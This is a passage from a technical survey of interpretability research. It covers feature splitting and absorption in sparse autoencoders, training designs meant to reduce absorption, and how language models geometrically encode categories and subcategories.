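| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

With 2,048 latents, separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" had replaced the broad latent in many cases. This effect is related to feature absorption, which is the subject of the next section. With 131,072 latents, the broad latent again covered nearly all cases, and each of the four beginnings also had its own latent.

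Peng and colleagues explain this by comparing mixed latents to molecules. An SAE with room for only one pet latent learns a mixture that responds to all pets. With two, it learns "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", and no latent covers pets in general. With three, it can learn "pet", "dog" and "cat". They suggest that the San Francisco latents clustered together in Claude are such mixtures, which share a feature for the region, and that the penalty on active latents was too high.

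Dictionary size may not be the main cause of the dip. The SAE with 2,048 latents could activate only 32 at a time, while the largest could activate 128. The dip disappeared when Peng and colleagues let the smaller SAEs activate 128 as well. The experiments also used embedding models, not the inner layers of a language model such as Claude.

Decomposing latents can't settle which dictionary contains the atomic features. Leask and colleagues describe a large dictionary's latents as sums of smaller, more general ones. Peng and colleagues do the reverse, describing a latent from a dictionary of 4,096 as a mixture of latents from a dictionary of 131,072, including ones for the word "transform", electrical transformers and the Transformers films. Each decomposition assumes that the dictionary used to describe the latents supplies the simpler units. The persistence of latents across dictionary sizes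 is better evidence for atomic features because it doesn't depend on that assumption.

Rare features persist less reliably. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on artificial data with known features. With about 3,000 equally common features, a TopK SAE's directions had an average similarity of 0.98 with the true ones. With 12,000 features, this fell to 0.18, and making some features much rarer than others also hurt recovery. Their proposed method replaces the encoder with a separate search for the best feature strengths for each input, and it recovered the features almost perfectly in all 16 settings. Some differences between dictionaries may therefore come from the standard encoder rather than the model's own categories.

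### When the network itself merges features

All of this assumes that the network keeps its features separate. Shi and colleagues describe experiments by Prieto and colleagues (2026) in which small networks used overlapping directions for features that tend to occur together, so that each feature helped to reconstruct the others. This happened when the network had few dimensions or when training penalised large weights. The directions formed clusters and circles like those in language models.

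For a network of this kind, the correct granularity is the one the network uses, even if people would draw finer distinctions. An SAE with one broad latent for several merged features would then describe the network accurately, and a larger SAE that separates them could add a distinction the network hardly uses.

Changing the narrow latents one at a time tests whether they affect the output differently. In GPT-2, Makelov and colleagues found at least ten latents for a distinction with only two values, the position of a name in a sentence. Each latent responded to a small set of sentences. The sets mostly didn't overlap and had no evident meaning, and Shi and colleagues found no study showing that the latents play different roles.

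The latents for "the" are better evidence of real splitting, because they make different next words more likely in machine learning and in algebra. But a compound of "the in technical writing" and "machine learning" would also make "dataset" more likely, so this difference doesn't show that the model has a separate feature for each subject.

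## Sparse autoencoders: when general features miss specific cases

In one of Peng and colleagues' dictionaries, the broad latent for "a" was inactive on three quarters of the inputs beginning with "ab", because a narrower latent activated instead. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues named this *feature absorption* in *A is for Absorption* (2024) and found it in every language-model SAE they tested. A latent affected by absorption can look reliable because nearly everything that activates it fits its name, but it misses some inputs that fit just as well. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use a latent to detect, say, deceptive text.

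### A latent for words that start with S

Chanin and colleagues studied spelling because the right answer is known for every word. They gave Gemma 2 2B prompts with lines such as "tartan has the first letter: T", ending with a word whose first letter the model had to supply. They recorded the activations at that word, trained a linear probe for each letter, and compared the probes with latents from Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs with about 16,000 or 65,000 latents each.

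One of the smaller SAEs has a latent that activates on most words starting with S. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its activations that are on S-words with the share of S-words it activates on, is 0.81. It doesn't activate on "short", although the probe classifies "short" correctly and the model can spell it. A latent for variants of "short" activates instead.

The "short" latent also carries the missing information about the letter. Its direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" probe, about a fifth of the general latent's. But it activates about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount along the probe's direction. Removing it reduced the model's preference for S far more than removing any other latent did. After the researchers took the probe's direction out of the latent, removing the rest had no significant effect. The model therefore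 uses the fact that "short" starts with S, and the SAE represents that fact in the "short" latent instead of the general one.

To measure how often this happens, Chanin and colleagues used a four-step procedure for each letter:

1. Find the latents that detect the letter. A further latent joins the set if it raises the F1 score by more than 0.03, so ordinary splitting, such as separate latents for "L" and "l", doesn't count as absorption.
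2. Collect the words that the probe classifies correctly but that activate none of these latents.
3. For each of these words, estimate how much every active latent contributes to the model's choice of letter.
4. Count the word as absorbed if the most important latent has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe and its effect exceeds the next largest by at least 1.0, measured in the model's raw output scores.

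The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number that the probe classifies correctly.

A linear probe is a fair standard for a latent because both separate activations with a flat boundary. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* that a ReLU latent activates on one side of such a boundary, so a single latent can separate a category perfectly only if a flat boundary can. If a probe succeeds where the latent fails, the geometry of the activations can't be the reason.

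Absorption was more common in the SAEs with 65,000 latents than in those with 16,000, and when fewer latents were active per token. It showed no obvious pattern by layer. *C²R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured an average absorption score of 0.19 in standard SAEs with 65,536 latents and about 100 active per token.

First-letter latents in very sparse SAEs were usually right when active but missed many words, while those in less sparse SAEs caught more words but were wrong more often. F1 scores were highest with roughly 25–50 active latents in the first half of the model and 50–100 in the second, but no SAE matched the probes. Changing an SAE's sparsity or size therefore reduces absorption but doesn't remove it.

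The effect of dictionary size alone is less certain than the effect of sparsity, because Peng and colleagues' largest dictionary recovered its broad latent but was also less sparse.

Chanin and colleagues think their rate is an underestimate, because it leaves out words where several latents share the absorbed information or where the general latent is still weakly active. The method also stops working after layer 17. By then the model has copied the letter to the position where it will answer, so removing latents at the original word has little effect.

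*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* uses a criterion for full absorption that needs no intervention, so it can be applied at any depth. The criterion is met when the main latents are all inactive and one other latent supplies at least 40% of the activation along the probe's direction. It does not show whether the model uses the information. A second score measures partial absorption.

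### Why the general latent stops activating

Suppose a network represents "Asia" and "India" as perpendicular directions **a** and **i**, each of length 1. India is in Asia, so a text about India has the activation vector **a** + **i**. A text about another Asian country has only **a**, if we ignore any direction for that country.

An SAE with separate latents for Asia and India activates both at strength 1 on the Indian text, for a total of 2. Suppose a unit-length latent along **a** + **i** replaces the India latent. Like the "red circle" latent, this merged latent rebuilds the whole vector on its own, at a strength of √2, or about 1.41. The L1 penalty is therefore lower if the Asia latent is inactive.

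The encoder can easily produce this pattern. If the Asia latent's encoder direction is **a** − **i**, its activation is 1 for a text about Japan and 1 − 1 = 0 for one about India. Over 100 texts about Asia, 10 of them about India, the total activation is 110 with separate latents and 90 + 14.1 = 104.1 with the merged latent.

Absorption needs no extra latents, unlike the switch to colour-and-shape compounds. A "red circle" latent can't replace the "red" or "circle" latent, because each feature also occurs without the other. But "India" never occurs without "Asia", so the SAE doesn't need a latent for **i** alone.

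Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with artificial data containing four features and an SAE with four latents. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When a specific feature occurred only alongside a general one, the SAE merged their directions in one latent, and the latent for the general feature became inactive whenever the specific feature was present.

Absorption can also be partial. If the merged latent takes over a fraction δ of the Asia direction, the total activation on an Indian text is

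(1 − δ) + √(1 + δ²),

which falls steadily from 2 at δ = 0 to 1.41 at δ = 1. Even a small step towards absorption lowers the penalty, so training has no barrier to cross. (Chanin and colleagues' own proof lets the merged direction grow longer than 1, and the total then falls from 2 to 1.)

A single merged latent fixes the ratio of "Asia" to "India", so it can't rebuild every text exactly if the strength of "Asia" varies. In a version of the artificial data with varying strengths, the general latent supplied a small correction. It activated at 0.22 when both features were at full strength, compared with 1.00 when the general feature occurred alone. It was inactive when the general feature's strength fell to 0.75.

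### Why an optimal dictionary cannot keep both

The example assumes directions at right angles. The condition for separate features in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* applies at any angle, for dictionaries trained with an L1 penalty and an ideal encoder. Take two latents whose directions are separated by an angle θ, and let z be the activation of the second. Rescale it as

r = (z − average of z) / (average of z),

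so that r is −1 when the second latent is inactive. The dictionary can be at an optimum only if −cos θ lies between the smallest and largest values of r found while the first latent is inactive.

Let the first latent be "Asia" and the second "India". Whenever "Asia" is inactive, "India" is too, so r is always −1. The condition then requires cos θ = 1, so the two latents point in the same direction. An optimal dictionary therefore cannot contain distinct latents for a category and one of its subcategories if the general latent is active whenever the specific one is.

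After absorption, the two latents are "Asia except India" and "India", which are never active together. If "India" is active at a constant strength on 10% of inputs, r ranges from −1 to 9 while the other latent is inactive, which covers every possible value of −cos θ. The pair is stable at any angle as long as neither latent is active on more than half the inputs. Feature splitting produces the same kind of solution by giving every country its own latent, whereas absorption leaves one latent for all the Asian countries that don't have their own.

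Leaving the specific feature out of the dictionary doesn't solve the problem either. If an optimal dictionary contains "dog" but not "labrador", a similar condition on reconstruction errors implies that the "dog" latent tilts towards the labrador direction.

The paper tested the first condition on an SAE for GPT-2 small. Among about 3,700 active latents, none of the 14 million pairs broke it on the kind of web text used in training. Some pairs broke it on code and on French and German text, and these pairs tended to be hierarchical. For example, one latent responded to islands and beaches on web text, but in code it was active only when a latent for indentation was also active.

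This supports the theory, but it also limits what an SAE can show about the network. The objective removes overlapping general and specific latents whether or not the network has separate features at both levels, so their absence from a dictionary isn't evidence that the network lacks a hierarchy.

The theory applies less directly to TopK SAEs. If a TopK SAE hasn't reached its limit on active latents, it can activate both the broad latent and a narrow one without penalty, which may be why Peng and colleagues' largest dictionary kept the broad latent along with the narrow ones.

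### Training objectives that discourage absorption

Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls, contain several dictionaries of increasing size, each including all the latents of the one before. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Martin-Linares and Ling, 2026) explains that each dictionary has to reconstruct the input without using later latents. The early latents therefore have to cover broad, common features.

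Suppose the smallest dictionary contains only the Asia latent. On a text about India, its squared error is 1 if the latent activates fully and 2 if it is inactive. Full absorption would add 1 to the error and reduce the L1 penalty by only 0.59λ, where λ is the penalty's weight, so it lowers the loss only if λ is above about 1.7. Absorbing a small fraction δ still lowers the loss, because it adds δ² to the error but reduces the penalty by nearly λδ. With λ = 0.5, the loss is lowest when δ is about 0.2, with the Asia latent active at 0.8 instead of 1.

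Jin and colleagues' method, C²R, adds a penalty computed over a whole batch of inputs. For each latent, it finds the latent with the most similar direction and takes the square root of each one's summed squared activations over the batch. It adds these two values and multiplies the sum by the squared cosine similarity of the two directions.

In the batch of 100 Asian texts, separate latents give √100 + √10 = 13.2, while full absorption gives √90 + √20 = 14.0. The batch measure therefore favors separate latents, unlike the L1 penalty, which favors absorption. The multiplier strengthens this preference because it is 0 for separate directions and 0.5 for "Asia" and the merged latent.

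Without the multiplier, the batch measure would favour a little absorption, and in this example it would discourage absorption only above 25%. Jin and colleagues' guarantee depends on the corresponding threshold, and 88.1% of the 4,555 absorption pairs they checked exceeded it.

They compared C²R with three other designs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, and the table gives averages over five training runs. Batch TopK limits the average number of active latents across a batch, and C²R and the other two designs build on it. OrtSAE penalises latents with similar directions. An output score of 1 would mean that replacing the activations with the SAE's reconstruction left the model's predictions unchanged.

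| SAE | Absorption score | Output score |
|---|---|---|
| Batch TopK | 0.191 | 0.962 |
| OrtSAE | 0.082 | 0.962 |
| C²R | 0.066 | 0.963 |
| Matryoshka | 0.036 | 0.960 |

The Matryoshka SAE had the least absorption by a clear margin, and its loss in output score was small. Jin and colleagues still prefer C²R because it doesn't make reconstruction worse. The difference between C²R and OrtSAE was within the variation between runs. Martin-Linares and Ling note that the Matryoshka design does well on a standard set of SAE tests, but that its latents can still be redundant and can change from one training run to the next.

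*Matching-pursuit SAEs* choose latents one at a time. They pick the latent that best matches the input, subtract its contribution, and repeat the search on what remains. This was meant to let a general latent come first and specific ones add detail. In tests on GPT-2 small, however, *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) found that these SAEs had the best reconstruction but significantly more absorption than ordinary TopK SAEs. The Asia example suggests a possible reason. A merged latent matches the Indian text with a strength of 1.41, compared with 1 for the Asia latent, so the search would pick the merged latent first and leave nothing for the Asia latent to explain.

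Cao and colleagues build a tree into their dictionary. A specific latent can activate only if its assigned general latent is active, and each level of the tree has to improve on the reconstruction from the levels above it. During training, the method reassigns specific latents that have stopped activating to general latents with more error left to explain.

Tree SAEs had about as little absorption as Matryoshka SAEs and clearly less than TopK SAEs. Absorption can still occur in a Tree SAE because a latent elsewhere in the tree can absorb part of a general feature. Many latents in the Tree SAEs also never activated.

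Cao and colleagues found that joint activation isn't enough to show that two latents belong to the same hierarchy. One latent responded to expressions of time such as "today" and "morning", but it was also weakly active on every input that activated a latent for "Republican" and "Democrat". By the usual test, the political latent would be a special case of the time latent. Cao and colleagues therefore also require both latents' directions to match a probe trained to detect the more specific feature. Tree SAEs produced many more pairs that passed both tests than the other designs did. This is less surprising because Cao and colleagues designed them to meet these conditions.

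### Do the latents form a hierarchy?

Less absorption doesn't guarantee a sensible set of categories. Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, set out seven requirements for a hierarchy of general and specific latents, and a way to measure each without human labels:

| Requirement | Measurement |
|---|---|
| Each latent responds to one kind of image | Similarity of the images that activate it |
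| A specific latent is narrower than its general latent | Whether the images that activate it are more alike |
| Specific latents under the same general latent are related | Similarity of their typical images |
| The general latent is active whenever the specific one is | How often this happens |
| The general latent is at least as strong as the specific one | How often this happens when both are active |
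| A general latent usually has an active specific latent | How often this happens |
| General and specific activations rise together | Rank correlation of their strengths |

As a check, they applied the first three measures to ImageNet's known class hierarchy. The specific class was narrower than the general one in 94% of cases.

They then trained six types of SAE on activations from CLIP, DINOv2 and Gemma 4 E2B, a Google model that handles both images and text. The SAEs had about 6,100 latents each and usually activated 64 at a time. The first four types were TopK, matching pursuit and two Matryoshka designs, one with nested dictionaries and the other with nested limits on the number of active latents. The fifth, EWG-SAE, divides its latents into fixed groups with different sparsity penalties. The sixth, H-SAE, gives each of 361 general latents its own group of 16 specific ones.

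Only H-SAE comes with an explicit hierarchy. For the others, Grandien and colleagues linked a general latent to a specific one if it was active for at least 90% of the specific latent's total activation over 500,000 images. They then removed very small groups and latents with an excessive number of links. The averages for CLIP over three training runs were:

| SAE | Latents in the hierarchy | General latents with specific ones below | Latents at the third level or deeper |
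|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 2,120 | 225 | 80 |
| EWG-SAE | 974 | 168 | 3 |
| Matryoshka, nested dictionaries | 1,012 | 99 | 2 |
| Matryoshka, nested activity limits | 3,341 | 1,372 | 1,147 |
| Matching pursuit | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| H-SAE | 6,137 | 361 | 0 |

Most of the hierarchies have only two levels. The TopK SAE's groups made sense, in that the specific latents were related to each other and narrower than the general ones. But a general latent was often active without any of its specific latents, and their activation strengths were poorly matched. EWG-SAE was no better than the TopK SAE.

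The Matryoshka SAE with nested dictionaries learned mostly broad latents, and the latents meant to be specific were about equally likely to be broader or narrower than their general latents. So a low absorption score, like the one Jin and colleagues measured for this kind of SAE on Gemma 2, doesn't ensure a useful hierarchy. H-SAE's fixed structure made general and specific latents activate together, but many of the specific latents had no clear meaning.

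Only the design with nested activity limits had substantial depth, but some of that depth may come from near-duplicates. About 1,700 of its latents shared more than half of their active images with another latent in the same group. Latents also became clearly narrower from the first level to the second, but hardly any more so below that.

### Soft absorption

Grandien and colleagues use the term "hard absorption" for cases in which the specific latent switches the general one off. The 90% rule excludes most of these cases. Among the remaining pairs, they found a soft form, in which both latents are active but the general one weakens as the specific one strengthens. The average correlation between their strengths was positive in every type of SAE, but each type had a substantial number of groups with a negative correlation.

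The L1 penalty caused the partial absorption in the Asia example, but most of these SAEs use TopK, which doesn't penalise activation strength. An ordinary TopK SAE can divide the shared direction between two active latents in any proportion without changing its loss, so its objective doesn't keep the general latent strong.

A weak general latent doesn't always indicate absorption. Grandien and colleagues point out that a photograph can show an egg clearly without showing that a chicken laid it, so the "egg" latent can reasonably be stronger than the "chicken" latent. A low correlation between the two is therefore weak evidence of absorption. A negative correlation is stronger evidence, but it might also mean that the image model's own signal for the general category has weakened. A probe for the category, like those in the first-letter task, could distinguish the two explanations, but Grandien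 and colleagues' measures don't use labelled categories.

### What comes from the dictionary and what comes from the model

The six types of SAE had much the same strengths and weaknesses on all three image models. Grandien and colleagues conclude that SAE training causes most of the difficulty, which fits the theory of absorption. The image model did affect the size of the hierarchies. The TopK SAE's hierarchy contained 833 latents for DINOv2 and 2,120 for CLIP, perhaps because DINOv2 gives most pairs of images almost unrelated vectors.

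The image model also seems to influence which categories are grouped together. In CLIP, the Matryoshka SAE with nested activity limits had a general latent for "pool", with specific latents for swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards. The billiards latent had two narrower ones below it. Swimming pools and billiard tables look quite different, but captions use the word "pool" for both, so Grandien and colleagues attribute this group to CLIP's language training.

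This explanation is plausible, but one group of latents isn't enough to establish it. The method that found "pool" also put latents for the moon and for plants under a latent that responded mainly to birds in flight, apparently because they were often active on the same images. A direct test would compare the similarity of swimming pools and billiard tables in CLIP's own activations with their similarity in DINOv2, which was trained without captions.

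## How language models arrange categories and subcategories

Sparse autoencoders tend to remove the overlap between a category and its subcategories, so they are a poor guide to how a model relates the two. A more direct approach is to choose the categories first and estimate a vector for each. In at least two language models, the vector for a subcategory is roughly the vector for the broader category plus a second vector perpendicular to it. Researchers disagree about what this shows, because ordinary word statistics can produce the same pattern.

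### From a category to a vector

*The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) studies the last step of a language model, where the model assigns a probability to each possible next token. The model represents the text so far as a vector ℓ and each token y in its vocabulary as a vector g(y). The probability of y is proportional to exp(ℓ · g(y)), so adding a vector v to ℓ changes the token's score, ℓ · g(y), by v · g(y).

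In this account, a category is a set of tokens, and a subcategory is a smaller set inside it. Park and colleagues require that adding a vector for "animal" to ℓ make animal words more likely without changing the relative probabilities of different animals. Adding it must also not change anything that can vary independently of being an animal, such as the language of the text.

The second requirement forces the animal vector to have the same dot product with every animal word. If the dot product were larger for "dog" than for "robin", adding the vector would favour dogs over robins. The vector therefore cannot represent some animals as more typical than others, though models match human ratings of typicality only weakly anyway. By the same argument, all non-animal words have the same dot product with the vector, which a suitable choice of origin sets to zero. Park and colleagues then choose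 the vector's length so that every animal word, projected onto the vector, lands at its tip.

A made-up model with three dimensions meets all these conditions. Let the category vectors be (2, 0, 0) for animal, (2, 2, 0) for bird and (2, 2, 2) for robin. The table shows how much each one raises the scores of four words:

| Word | Position | Adding "animal" | Adding "bird" | Adding "robin" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
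| robin | (2, 2, 2) | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| owl | (2, 2, −4) | 4 | 8 | 0 |
| dog | (2, −2, 0) | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| lorry | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The difference between bird and animal is (0, 2, 0), which is perpendicular to the animal vector. Adding it raises birds by 4, lowers dogs by 4 and leaves lorries unchanged, so it represents being a bird rather than some other animal. If it were not perpendicular to the animal vector, making the text more about animals would also change the balance between birds and dogs, which the definition rules out. The difference between robin and bird, (0, 0, 2), is perpendicular to the bird vector for the same reason.

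The category vectors overlap considerably, with a cosine similarity of 0.71 between animal and bird and 0.82 between bird and robin. Park and colleagues note that this overlap could make it hard for a sparse autoencoder to separate the features for "animal" and "bird". On their account, the merged latent for Asia and India in the absorption example would point in the same direction as the model's category vector for India.

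Sibling categories, such as bird, fish and mammal, should form a *simplex* (a triangle for three categories, a tetrahedron for four, and so on). If the model can set the three probabilities freely, there must be a direction that makes fish more likely without changing the relative probabilities of bird and mammal. If the three vectors lay on one line, no direction along it could do this. In a triangle, the direction from the bird–mammal side to the fish corner, at right angles to that side, does. The triangle should also be perpendicular to the animal vector, since moving between its corners changes only the kind of animal.

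### The test on WordNet

Park and colleagues tested the theory on Gemma-2B, a predecessor of the Gemma 2 2B model used in the absorption experiments, and on Meta's LLaMA-3-8B. They used the 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories from WordNet that had at least 50 entries in Gemma's vocabulary. Plurals and capitalised forms counted as separate entries, so a noun category could qualify with about 13 nouns. Even so, the narrowest animal categories were groups such as passerines (the order that includes robins) and even-toed ungulates, not single species.

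They first whitened the token vectors so that the vocabulary varied equally in every direction. For each category, they then computed the mean m and covariance C of its members' vectors. The category's vector points along C⁻¹m (they used a substitute for the inverse because there were fewer words than dimensions), which gives more weight to features on which the members agree closely and are far from zero. Its length is that of the projection of m onto this direction.

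To check that such vectors exist, Park and colleagues estimated each one from 70% of a category's words and tested it on the rest. The theory predicts a score of 1 for members of the category and 0 for other words. The held-out members averaged close to 1 and random words close to 0. When they shuffled the vectors among the tokens, the held-out members' average also fell to about 0.

They also checked what happens when the text's vector moves from "plant" towards "animal". A step of length 1 raised the log-odds of animal words over plant words by 5.1 on average. It barely changed the log-odds between mammals and reptiles on average (−0.06), but the changes for individual mammal-reptile pairs had a standard deviation of 1.2, enough to change the odds about threefold. This check is not fully independent of the dot products, because at the last step the changes follow directly from them.

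Finally, the cosine similarity between each parent category and the difference between child and parent was close to zero across the hierarchy, as predicted.

### What the right angles show

Gemma-2B's vectors have 2,048 dimensions, and the cosine similarity between two random directions in that space typically has a magnitude of about 0.02 (1/√2048). *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a critique posted on the forum LessWrong, argues that whitening and high dimensionality explain the results. It reports similar plots for emotions, for categories of random objects, and for token vectors from an untrained model.

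The critique gives an example with six tokens, a to f, whose vectors are all perpendicular. Call a, b and c "bleggs", and call a alone a "lant". These categories are meaningless, but if the blegg vector is the average of a, b and c, it is perpendicular to the difference between lant and blegg. (The critique uses the sum, which isn't perpendicular to that difference, but its argument works with the average.) Whitening brings real token vectors closer to perpendicular, although 256,000 of them can't all be perpendicular in 2,048 dimensions.

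High dimensionality alone doesn't explain the WordNet result, as a line of algebra shows. For a parent vector p and a child vector c,

p · (c − p) = p · c − ‖p‖².

If the parent vector p and the child vector c are unrelated, p · c is about zero, so p · (c − p) is negative. If they also have equal lengths, the cosine similarity between p and c − p is about −0.71. A value near zero therefore requires a large overlap between child and parent. Park and colleagues' control with randomly chosen parents gave values far from zero, as expected, but almost any related pair would give values closer to zero than those.

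The more serious problem is that the parent's words include the child's. If the vectors are random and each category vector is the average of its members' vectors, this overlap alone makes p · c equal ‖p‖², as with the bleggs. Park and colleagues confirmed that when they used all the words, shuffled token vectors still gave right angles.

In a reply to an earlier version of the critique, Park agreed that the original experiments lacked sufficient baselines and described a better control. The researchers drew a separate 70% sample of words for every category, so the child's sample was no longer contained in the parent's. The value for shuffled vectors then fell to around −0.2, while the value for real vectors stayed near zero. Averaging random vectors gives −0.24 when the child has half its parent's words, so the control behaves as expected.

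This is reasonable evidence that the right angles depend on meaning. It shows that the words in a category share a component, which also appears in words left out of the estimate. It also shows that the words in a subcategory have about as much of this component as the category's other words.

In the reply, Park also disputes the critics' example of emotions. Park says their plot, which seemed to show joy perpendicular to sadness, contained no estimated vector for joy. When that vector was included, the similarity between joy and sadness was 0.22. Under the theory, joy and sadness can have positive similarity, even though they are opposites, because both are emotions.

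Simplices are weak evidence because a few vectors in 2,048 dimensions will form one unless something confines them to a lower-dimensional space. The critics also found simplices for nonsense categories. A more demanding prediction is that the words in each category cluster at that category's corner of the simplex, but in Gemma they do so only loosely.

The right angles also depend on whitening, since they disappeared when Park and colleagues only centred the vectors. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (Kozlowski and Boutyline, 2026) examined middle layers without whitening and found substantial overlap between 32 scales such as beautiful–ugly and soft–hard. In a small Llama model, three dimensions held over 45% of the scales' variance, compared with 9% if the scales had been perpendicular. Moving a word along one scale changed the model's ratings on the others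 roughly in proportion to their cosine similarity with that scale. These scales aren't nested categories, so the finding doesn't contradict the hierarchy result, but it is a reason not to expect right angles throughout a model.

### Hierarchies in the middle layers

Park and colleagues' method covers only the last layer and single-token words. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (Sakata, Ito and colleagues, 2026) extends the study to earlier layers and to longer names such as "Babe Ruth". Its method, *linear hierarchical encoding*, predicts a parent concept's representation from its child's.

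For the prompt "Tokyo is part of", let s be the activation vector at the end of "Tokyo" in one layer, and o the average vector for "Japan" in a later layer. The method approximates the model's computation between them as

o ≈ Ws + b,

where W averages the slopes of that computation over many examples. Running the map backwards turns each parent's vector into a direction in the child's layer. To read off a child's parent, the researchers choose the direction with the largest dot product. To edit the parent, they subtract the old parent's direction from the child's activations and add the new one, at every layer.

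Sakata and colleagues trained the maps on some branches of a hierarchy and tested them on others. For example, they trained on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested on Asia and Africa. They used only relations that the models already answered correctly in a multiple-choice test. They counted an edit as successful if the new parent became more probable than the old one.

| Domain | Llama 3.1 8B: parent read correctly | Llama 3.1 8B: edit succeeded | Qwen3 14B: parent read correctly | Qwen3 14B: edit succeeded |
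|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | 70% | 65% | 76% | 55% |
| Research topics | 53% | 12% | 58% | 12% |
| People | 88% | 64% | 85% | 25% |
| Organisations | 96% | 52% | 90% | 46% |
| Organisms | 75% | 53% | 80% | 12% |

With shuffled parent labels, accuracy fell below 2% in all four models tested, so the method recovers individual parents, not just the difference between general and specific terms. Random edits of the same size almost never worked. But the criterion for success was lenient, and in Llama 3.1 8B the new parent ranked first among all candidates in only 31% of cases.

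The gap between reading and editing is largest for organisms in Qwen3 14B. The parent category is clearly present in the activations, but editing along the directions this method finds has little effect on the model's answer. Directions that work for editing also seem to be domain-specific. In Llama 3.1 8B, replacing separate maps for the five domains with a single map reduced the share of parents read correctly from 75% to 66%, and the share of successful edits from 56% to 36%.

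The readings for different levels don't always agree. For Leping, a city in China, the method got the country wrong (India) but the region right (Eastern Asia). For dolphins, it found the narrow group, Cetacea, but placed them among fish instead of mammals. The method can therefore recover a model's broad category for an item while missing the narrow one, or the reverse.

Sakata and colleagues then tested whether changing only the direct parent also changes the levels above it. If Tokyo moves from Japan to China, its region and continent should stay the same, but if it moves to France, both should change. These are the success rates for locations in Llama 3.1 8B:

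| New country for Tokyo, as an example | Country | Region | Continent |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 42% changed | 85% kept | 85% kept |
| Turkey | 32% changed | 55% changed | 85% kept |
| France | 30% changed | 56% changed | 63% changed |

In one successful case, the researchers edited the model to place Tiberias in Morocco instead of Israel, and the model then ranked Northern Africa above Western Asia and Africa above Asia. Editing a place's country often changes its region and continent in this way, but the high rates in the "kept" cells are partly due to edits that had no effect. If the percentages in the first row cover the same places, the country changed and the region stayed the same in at least 27% of cases.

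Moves to another continent changed the continent about twice as often as the country. This would make sense if the directions for France and Japan, for example, differ mostly in what separates Europe from Asia and less in what is specific to either country. Sakata and colleagues caution that the results don't establish that a change passes from one level to the next inside the model.

### An explanation from word co-occurrence

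In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026), the geometry needs no special mechanism for hierarchy, because it follows from how often words appear near each other. The argument has four steps:

1. Words that are close in WordNet tend to occur together more often than chance. To measure this, Nava and Wyart use M = (P_ij − P_iP_j) / ½(P_ij + P_iP_j), where P_ij is the probability of finding words i and j together and P_i and P_j are their separate probabilities. M is 0 for a pair at chance level and 1 for a pair that occurs together three times as often. In English Wikipedia, its average falls roughly exponentially with the number of steps between two words in the hierarchy.
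2. Word2vec, an older method for learning word vectors, approximately produces vectors whose dot products equal M. The strongest patterns among the words are therefore the eigenvectors of M, and their eigenvalues measure how much each pattern contributes.
3. In a symmetric tree, swapping two sibling branches changes no distances. Each eigenvector can therefore take one of two forms. It either treats all the words at a given level alike, or it gives opposite values to two sibling branches and zero to everything outside them.
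4. The table of numbers that determines a narrow split is a corner of the larger table for a broader split. A standard theorem about symmetric matrices then guarantees that the broader split's largest eigenvalue is at least as big.

The theory thus predicts a coarse-to-fine order, much as the singular-value theory does for tables of properties. Nava and Wyart's example is a tree of seven words, in which "organism" divides into "plant" and "animal", and these divide into "flower", "tree", "bird" and "fish". Their fitted exponential curve gives M as about 1.97 × 0.29^d at distance d. The largest eigenvalue, 3.47, belongs to the pattern common to all the words. The pattern separating plants from animals has the next largest, 2.71, which in this small tree is only 1.5 times the 1.80 for each of the patterns separating birds from fish and flowers from trees.

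To test the prediction, Nava and Wyart sampled up to 5,000 trees of 15 words from WordNet for each starting word. They built word2vec-style vectors from Wikipedia and took the token vectors of Gemma-2B. For both sets of vectors, the leading eigenvectors matched the predicted ones much better than they did with the words shuffled. The match in Gemma held with and without whitening.

They also repeated Park and colleagues' test on vectors computed from the fitted curve alone, with separate 70% samples. The difference between the child and parent vectors was again nearly perpendicular to the parent vector, but not exactly, even without noise. The shuffled-word control can't rule out this explanation, because shuffling destroys the co-occurrence pattern along with the meaning.

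Co-occurrence is therefore enough to produce the right angles, but Gemma may have acquired them another way. Nava and Wyart's theory describes word2vec, and they have not extended it to the training of transformers. The theory is also compatible with Park and colleagues' theorem, which describes the geometry a model needs for its categories to be cleanly adjustable, but not how training produces that geometry.

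Word counts also can't fully explain how models represent words in context. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, compared words in a neutral prompt with the same words in prompts about their category, appearance or typical situations. Changing the prompt moved each word's representation in its own direction, and no single direction explained more than 15% of the variance in these movements. The movements were similar across models, and Hu and colleagues report that co-occurrence statistics alone don't explain why different models represent concepts similarly. The experiments didn't test nested categories, so they limit the scope of Nava and Wyart's explanation without contradicting it.

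### Rare subcategories

In the co-occurrence theory, rarity does not by itself weaken a split, because M measures how often two words co-occur relative to chance. But rarity does make M harder to estimate. Random variation is about 20, or 5%, for a pair of words expected to appear 400 times in a text collection, and about 2, or 50%, for a pair expected to appear four times.

Noise matters most when eigenvalues are close together, as they are for the many narrow splits in a large hierarchy. It can mix the directions for these splits, so a direction that should separate two flowers also partly separates two fish. Both distinctions may still be recoverable from several directions together, but no single direction would represent either one cleanly.

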